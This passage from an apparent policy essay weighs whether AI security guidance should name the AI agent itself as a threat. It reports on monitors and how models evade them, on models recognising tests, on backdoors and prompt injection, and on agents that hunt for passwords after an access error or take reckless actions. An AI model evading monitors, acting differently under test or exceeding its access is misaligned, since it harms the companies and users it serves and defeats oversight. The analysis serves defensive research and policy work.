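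The sequence of actions may be identical in all four versions, so investigators have to examine the cause separately from the actions. Logged inputs would contain the attacker's text in the first version and the ambiguous instruction in the third. A backdoor may leave nothing in the logs that anyone recognises as a trigger. In the fourth version, investigators would find an access error, then a search for another way in, and no instruction that explains the search. This is good evidence for the fourth version, but it partly depends on ruling out a backdoor.

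Monitoring checks records of the agent's activity while the agent is still working. It relies on harmful behaviour looking different from normal behaviour. OpenAI concludes from its tests that monitoring only a model's actions would catch many highly destructive ones, but that subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake. An agent that logs in as an administrator and exports a whole table should trigger an alarm, but one that takes 50 records a day for its tests probably wouldn't.

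For this reason, OpenAI's monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This helps separate the third version from the fourth, since an agent that mistakenly believes it has permission should write that it does. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The company now calls monitoring an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's own alignment.

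Monitoring internal states, which provision 12.3 recommends where useful, might avoid the dependence on what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied whether models represent that they are being tested. It examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For each model, it compared internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user with activity on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, and used the difference as a detector.

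At the best layer of each model, the detector separated real conversations from test questions with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models rarely mentioned tests in their answers, and a second model acting as judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of the answers. The detector's score for a prompt also poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test when answering it.

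A model's internal activity can contain information that its output doesn't. In a finding more relevant to the stolen password, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. A detector for that awareness would be very useful to our company, because it would distinguish an overreaching agent from one that had misread its instructions. But nobody has shown that an ordinary operator could run one reliably, even with access to the model's internal activity.

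### Testing a model that may recognise the test

Provisions 9.1 and 9.2 require developers and operators to test a system before release and deployment. A test is useful for the fourth version only if it includes a task that access controls block and a password within the agent's reach, and if the agent behaves in use as it did in the test. The second condition is safe to assume for most software, but language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

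In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI tested the honesty and obedience of versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in its training. They also examined the model's written reasoning. During a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, the share of samples in which it said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of the training tasks in that stage were alignment tests, so the developers hadn't directly taught the model to recognise them. OpenAI restated the result in a March 2026 post written with Apollo.

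Later alignment training didn't reliably remove the habit. The March post uses a broader measure, which counts any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model. In a test with an impossible coding task, the rate of such reasoning fell only from 62.1% at the end of the earlier stage to 58.3% in the released model. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, the rate fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model had improved or had just stopped writing such thoughts down.

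Newer models are better at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was part of a benchmark. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

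These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not what it does with that ability. A coding agent at work isn't usually asked whether it is in a test. Li and colleagues also drew their real-use records from public sources, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. They found that the scores depended partly on which model had written the records.

Models vary widely in how often they mention, unprompted, that they are being evaluated. Apollo tested Astra for three days before its release and found that it did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Newer models don't always have higher rates, though. Forkast reports that in an earlier set of Apollo's tests, whose figures aren't comparable with these, the rate was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16%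 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

Recognising a test matters for security only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. The 2025 study found that it did affect o3's rate of misconduct, but in many tests o3 misbehaved as often as before while reasoning more about oversight. Anthropic looked for an effect in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing its internal representation of being tested. This modestly increased some misconduct, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other measures, according to a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that asking "is this a test?" may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this in real use.

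Some evidence also favours Astra. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address awareness that a model doesn't write down. For this reason, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls for evaluators to get access to models' internals.

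Replaying real tasks is probably the best test for our company, because the agent sees the same code and requests as in its real work. OpenAI tested how realistic its replays were by asking another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. We could add a blocked login and a decoy password to some of our own past tasks.

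If the agent takes the decoy, it may have done so because it recognised a simulation and expected no real harm. AISI couldn't tell how far that explained Astra's attacks in its simulations. The company should still treat taking the decoy as a failure, because Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking real targets after reasoning that the targets were part of an exercise. If the agent leaves the decoy alone, the evidence is weaker, and the company shouldn't loosen the agent's permissions because of it.

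The other versions need different tests. Testers can plant hostile text to test the first version and write ambiguous instructions to test the third. They may miss a backdoor because they don't know its trigger.

### Restoring the original model

Provision 5.3.1 recommends that operators be able to restore "a known good state", and the 2023 guidelines call for providers to be able to do so after a compromise. This assumes that the system was once good and that something then changed it. Restoring a database may repair damage to the company's records in any version, but it can't bring back data that has already left.

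For the model, the assumption fits tampering best. If an intruder added a backdoor by altering the model's weights after delivery, replacing the altered file with the original removes it. Provision 8.1.2 helps by requiring developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which let a customer check whether a file has changed.

In the second version, someone at the supplier tampered with the model before delivery. The supplier's hash then matches the tampered file, and every backup the customer made is a copy of that file. The customer needs a copy from before the tampering, if the supplier has one, or a different model.

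Neither prompt injection nor a misread instruction changes the model's weights. The company should remove the attacker's text from whatever the agent reads, or rewrite the instruction if the agent misread it. In either case, it should change the administrator's password. It should also check the agent's stored notes and settings, because the attacker's text may have been copied there.

A tendency the model acquired in its original training is in its weights, so every backup has it too. A restored model given the same task under the same conditions will likely produce the same result, though language models can respond differently to the same task.

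The company could instead go back to an older model, but that might not be safer. By OpenAI's figures, the older Sol looks for ways around warnings more than three times as often as Astra, though it has fewer flags for credential searching. The company could also ask the supplier to retrain the model, and would then have to test the new version, as provision 11.2 recommends for major updates. In the meantime, it can give the agent a machine with no passwords on it and block uploads at the network, which would protect the customer records even if the model never improved.

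## Whether baseline security guidance should name the AI system as a threat

Neither the UK Code nor the ETSI standard includes a test in which a company blocks its own agent's task, leaves a decoy password nearby and sees what the agent does. A team would think of this test only if it already regarded the agent as a possible source of a compromise. If baseline guidance named the AI system as a threat, every team that followed it would have to consider that possibility. There are reasonable objections to naming the AI system, and some have only partial answers.

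### Security work and safety work

Most drafters have left the AI system off their lists of threats because they treat security as defence against adversaries and safety as a matter of how the system behaves. DSIT set the scope of the Code this way. In its response to NIST's January 2026 request for information, Anthropic found the same pattern across NIST's documents. The guidance on misuse excludes accidental harm to public safety, the guidance on secure development excludes deployment and operation, and the taxonomy of attacks excludes design flaws. Anthropic calls each boundary reasonable on its own terms, but together they leave out an agent that causes harm without being compromised or misused.

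The separation is practical because security teams know how to estimate an attacker's goals and resources, whereas the tendencies of a language model are still a research subject. It also avoids shared vocabulary, which can mislead. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls its method "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cyber security.

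But security already covers more than adversaries. NIST's method for risk assessments includes accidents and structural failures, and security teams routinely plan for risks from employees with authorized access. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute summary of more than 80 responses to a NIST request, reports that the telecoms company Ericsson described agents as "new insiders". In the request, NIST counted uncompromised models as a possible threat to confidentiality, availability and integrity, the three properties that cyber security is supposed to protect.

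*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, argues that conventional cyber security "cannot be the answer to the problem of AI insiders" and proposes that protective security practitioners and AI experts work on the problem jointly. Cyber security guidance should still mention the problem, because its readers decide which passwords and databases an AI insider can reach.

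### Systems that cannot act

DSIT wrote the Code for all AI technologies, including many that can't break into anything. A simple fraud detector, for example, only gives each payment a score. If the Code required every developer to treat the AI system as a possible source of a compromise, the detector's developer would have to document why the detector can't steal passwords.

One pointless paragraph adds little work for readers, but a baseline can collect many. Poireault (2026) reports in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* that John Sotiropoulos, who wrote the implementation guide and helps lead OWASP's work on agents, spoke in June of a "cognitive tax" on teams that keep receiving new guidance. He was talking about large, frequently updated documents in general. ACT, a trade association for app developers, told NIST not to assume that everyone has the capacity of the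 largest companies, because doing so could lock out small developers.

This objection is good against a provision that applies to every system, but weak against one that applies only to systems able to act. The Code already contains conditional provisions, such as Provision 4.3, which applies only where an organisation relies on human oversight as a risk control. DSIT also describes its codes as modular, so that organisations can find the provisions relevant to their functions and the types of technology they use or make.

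### Whether the controls would change

Naming the system might also make little practical difference. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and controls on running agents. Several also wanted at least one fixed rule outside the model, because prompt injection gets past the defences inside it. Controls that limit what an agent can do when hidden text takes it over also limit what it can do when there is no hidden text. A baseline could therefore list good controls without explaining why an agent might misbehave. This argument is inferred from the respondents' recommendations, and none of them is known to have used it against naming the system.

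It works for controls that block the action itself, but not for controls that depend on the agent to ask permission or report honestly, as the different versions of the customer-table upload showed.

The argument also leaves out a common defence against prompt injection, keeping hostile text away from the agent. A company might let its coding agent read only documents written by its own staff. It might then give the agent wider access because it has removed the danger its threat model describes. But even without hostile text, an access error is enough to start the agent looking for a password, and the wider access would make the result worse.

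### Intent and responsibility

People usually assume that a threat actor wants to do harm and deserves the blame for it. If guidance listed an AI system beside criminals and spies, readers might think the system was malicious when it was only pursuing an objective. A company whose agent had broken into a hospital's server might also blame the agent to avoid responsibility. This objection is another reconstruction, since none of the agencies discussed here is known to have raised it.

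The worry about language that implies malice is justified. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes rogue agents as ones that "act maliciously while appearing legitimate", which is a strange description of an agent that takes a password to finish a sales report. But drafters can describe harmful actions without attributing motives. NIST did so in the announcement of its request, writing that models "may take actions that harm security even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Risk assessors already list floods as a source of harm, though floods have no motives.

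Naming the AI system as a threat would probably make it harder for companies to escape responsibility. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that a published NIST standard, even a voluntary one, would become a benchmark for reasonable diligence in negligence cases. If the same happened to the UK Code or the ETSI standard, a company could hardly call its agent's break-in unforeseeable when planning for one was part of the guidance it claimed to follow. Naming the threat also seems compatible with holding people responsible, since the European Commission's code counts AI models among possible insider threats and requires signatories to assign responsibility for risks at every level, from the board to operational teams.

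### What teams test for

The main practical argument for naming the AI system as a threat is that teams test for the threats on their list. Anthropic points out that NIST's guide to incident response gives seven example incidents, each of which begins with "an attacker". A tester working from those examples would have no reason to block an agent and watch what it did next. Anthropic also argues that measurement, evaluation and standards will be difficult to build until there are clear definitions of what can go wrong with an uncompromised agent.

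The evidence for naming the AI system as a threat in baseline guidance is indirect, and OpenAI's experience counts partly against doing so. OpenAI had included model autonomy in its safety framework in 2023, yet in June 2026 its on-call team saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run despite a security alert. Evidently, the people who handle alerts won't necessarily act on a threat because it is listed in their company's safety framework. They are more likely to use security guidance, which is a reason to name the threat there. But naming it without including a test or procedure may achieve very little.

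Some controls also fail unnoticed if a team assumes the system will cooperate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, described a "synthetic insider threat" in its response to NIST. An agent's access is authorised, so defences at the edge of the network let it through. It has no colleagues who might notice it acting strangely. It can also gather data and credentials in small steps, each of which the rules permit.

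The institute's conclusion that such an agent would be "entirely invisible" to conventional detection is too strong. Good logs would still record the agent's steps, and OpenAI's monitors did flag agents that took credentials without permission. But OpenAI had built those monitors to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. A company that had never considered that its agents might misbehave would probably have bought monitoring designed to detect intruders.

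Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* lists more dramatic examples: whistleblowing, blackmail, sabotage and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its owner's control. The paper compares them with the leaks and sabotage that insider-risk programmes already cover. Apollo describes these as preliminary forms of behaviour observed in research settings, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary company will have trouble. The Medicare breach and the gym assistant's changes to a booking system are better reasons for a baseline to mention the AI system, because in both cases somebody had given the agent an ordinary task.

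### Incident plans and the question of ownership

An incident plan written to deal with intruders may lead staff to look for the wrong cause. Suppose the company with the coding agent discovers that an administrator's account has exported its customer table. Following the plan, staff change the administrator's password, search her laptop for malware and block unfamiliar IP addresses. These steps are sensible, but if the agent used the password and nobody suspects it, the agent will get the same task the next night and may find another password.

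The definition of an incident adds to the problem. In the American definition, a cyber security incident jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It has permission to read every document it uses. In another, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation.

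Anthropic's examples all involve agents that stay within their permissions. An agent that logs in with somebody else's password has exceeded its permissions, so the existing definition may fit this more serious case reasonably well. But responders would learn where to look from a plan that listed the agent as a possible cause, not from the definition. According to Poireault, OWASP's June 2026 paper on agents calls for safety and security teams to respond to incidents jointly, which would also help.

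When security and safety documents each leave the threat from the AI system to the other, no one takes responsibility for it. DSIT, for example, left it to the AI Safety Institute, but safety documents can omit it too. According to Anthropic, NIST's April 2024 public draft of its profile for generative AI named misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour as a risk, but the final version three months later did not. *AI Insider Risk* (2025), a later version of the personnel security paper, observes that few organisations are thinking seriously about how to protect themselves from AI insiders.

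Adding a cross-reference to the Code, such as advice that operators ask the developer for its safety test results, would improve on the present arrangement. But operators would have to know what to ask for, and explaining that would come close to naming the threat. The only drawback of covering the subject in both kinds of document is some repetition.

### The wording of the EU code

The European Union's code shows that drafters can name an AI model as a threat in a formal document. Its Safety and Security chapter defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Under Measure 6.1, signatories specify the threat actors their security is meant to stop, which must at least include insider threats. Appendix 4.4 commits them to guard against insider threats, including "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models".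 A company that follows the code has to include the AI model in its threat model and choose defences against it, which is the most explicit degree of anticipation.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. A recital states that it is not for providers of AI systems. It also does not cover a firm that buys a coding agent for its engineers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is legally binding. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A signatory may replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. The chapter therefore has more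 legal weight than the UK Code but applies to far fewer companies.

A general baseline shouldn't copy the wording as it stands. The word "hostile" reintroduces intent, and an agent that borrows a password to finish its task isn't hostile in any ordinary sense. The security commitment also mainly protects the model and its provider, because it concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of models. An agent that enters a third party's server falls largely outside it.

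The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one that anybody can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a better model for free, but it makes less sense for sabotage, because a weaker model may still damage the systems it works on.

The suggested measures fit people better than models. Background checks, staff training and "periodic personnel integrity testing" are for employees. For models, the European Commission's code suggests sandboxes to guard against self-exfiltration and checks for tampering in the training data to guard against sabotage. Those checks might expose an attacker who poisoned the data, but they would probably miss a model that had learned to sabotage without any tampering.

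Other parts of the chapter fit the incidents of 2026 better. Every signatory must assess loss of control as a risk. The chapter's list of model propensities, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same situation would have. That definition fits the Medicare agent rather well and doesn't require malice. Signatories must also report a serious cyber security breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The report goes to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, so even this rule doesn't ensure that the victim finds out.

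### OWASP's entry on rogue agents

OWASP's non-binding list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, published in December 2025, is for organisations that build or adopt agents. Its last entry, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents". In its launch post, OWASP (2025) described these as agents that had begun to show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and cited an incident involving Replit, a coding platform, as an example. It added that the risks on the list were not theoretical.

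These words name the system as a source of threat more plainly than anything in the Code or the ETSI standard. Still, the entry appears to mix two sources, the system itself and an attacker who compromises it, because it covers agents that are "compromised or misaligned", according to TechRepublic. A team could consider only compromised agents and believe that it had dealt with ASI10. The word "rogue" makes this more likely, because the agencies' May 2026 guidance uses it only for compromised agents.

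OWASP's list may still reach more teams than the EU's code, because the agencies' 2026 guidance and the ETSI guide both refer readers to OWASP's work. Given Sotiropoulos's part in both the guide and OWASP, the next edition of the guide could easily refer to ASI10. However, a team would find the entry only if it followed the reference.

The three available wordings compare as follows.

| Source | Operative words | Who it is for | Does it bind? | Main weakness as a model |
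|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | "sabotage carried out by models" | Providers of the most advanced models | Voluntary to sign, but tied to legal duties | Defines insider threats as hostile |
| OWASP | "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" | Organisations that build or adopt agents | No | Shares an entry with hijacked agents |
| NIST | "the behavior of uncompromised models" | People answering a request for information | No | Asks questions and sets no practice |

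NIST's phrase is the best starting point for a baseline. It assumes nothing about motive, and security teams will understand from the word "uncompromised" that the usual explanation, an attacker, doesn't apply.

### A provision for systems that act through tools

A middle course would be to name the threat only for systems that can act through tools. An addition to provision 3.1 of the Code might read: "Where an AI system can choose and carry out actions through tools, Developers and System Operators shall include in their threat modelling unauthorised actions that the system might take, without direction from an attacker, to reach its objective." A second sentence could use "should" to recommend that they test what the system does when access controls block its task. The threat analysis would then be part of the minimum that DSIT expects, but a small firm that couldn't run the test would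 still meet the requirement.

NIST limited its request to agents whose actions "affect external state", meaning that they make lasting changes outside the agent system, and left out ordinary chatbots. This is slightly too narrow for a threat model, because an agent that only reads can still read files it has no right to see. Anthropic's salary example involves no lasting change. The condition "through tools" covers that example, since the agent needs a tool to search the documents.

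The fraud detector would be exempt even if the bank automatically blocked payments based on its scores, because ordinary code would decide what to do with each score by a fixed rule. A chatbot that can issue refunds would be covered, though its threat model might need only a few lines on refunds. An assistant that suggests commands for an engineer to run would be exempt, which is harder to justify because engineers sometimes paste commands without reading them. Drafters could accept that gap to keep the condition quick to apply.

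A company that sells a language model without tools might also claim the exemption, even though the behavior of searching for passwords would come from the model's training. The provision should therefore extend to developers who offer a model for use in agents. Provision 3.2 would then require them to warn operators about any such behavior they couldn't remove.

Provision 3.1.1 already requires a new analysis when a system's configuration changes, including when it gains tools after its first threat model. The new provision would not help with what OWASP calls shadow AI, AI tools that employees use without the organisation's knowledge, because nobody would carry out the analysis.

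The amount of work could depend on what the agent can reach. Anthropic told NIST that a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an agent with write access to production systems. OWASP's maturity model, as Poireault describes it, makes a similar distinction. Organisations compare six levels of adoption, from shadow AI to agents they build themselves, with four levels of governance. If governance is too weak for an agent, they can add agent-specific controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until existing controls are enough. The second option is useful for a small firm that can revoke an agent's password but may be unable to afford continuous monitoring.

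This kind of change would also match the most common position that Wallsten and Oh Lam report among respondents to NIST, which was to extend existing frameworks to cover agents instead of creating a new regime. The respondents were discussing American documents, but the UK Code could take an addition just as easily. DSIT has promised to update the Code anyway and, unlike ETSI, doesn't need a vote of national standards bodies to change the text. DSIT could also make a smaller change by adding the actions of an uncompromised agent to the introduction's list of risks that set AI apart from other software, which already includes data poisoning, model obfuscation and indirect prompt injection. However, that addition wouldn't require anyone to address the risk.
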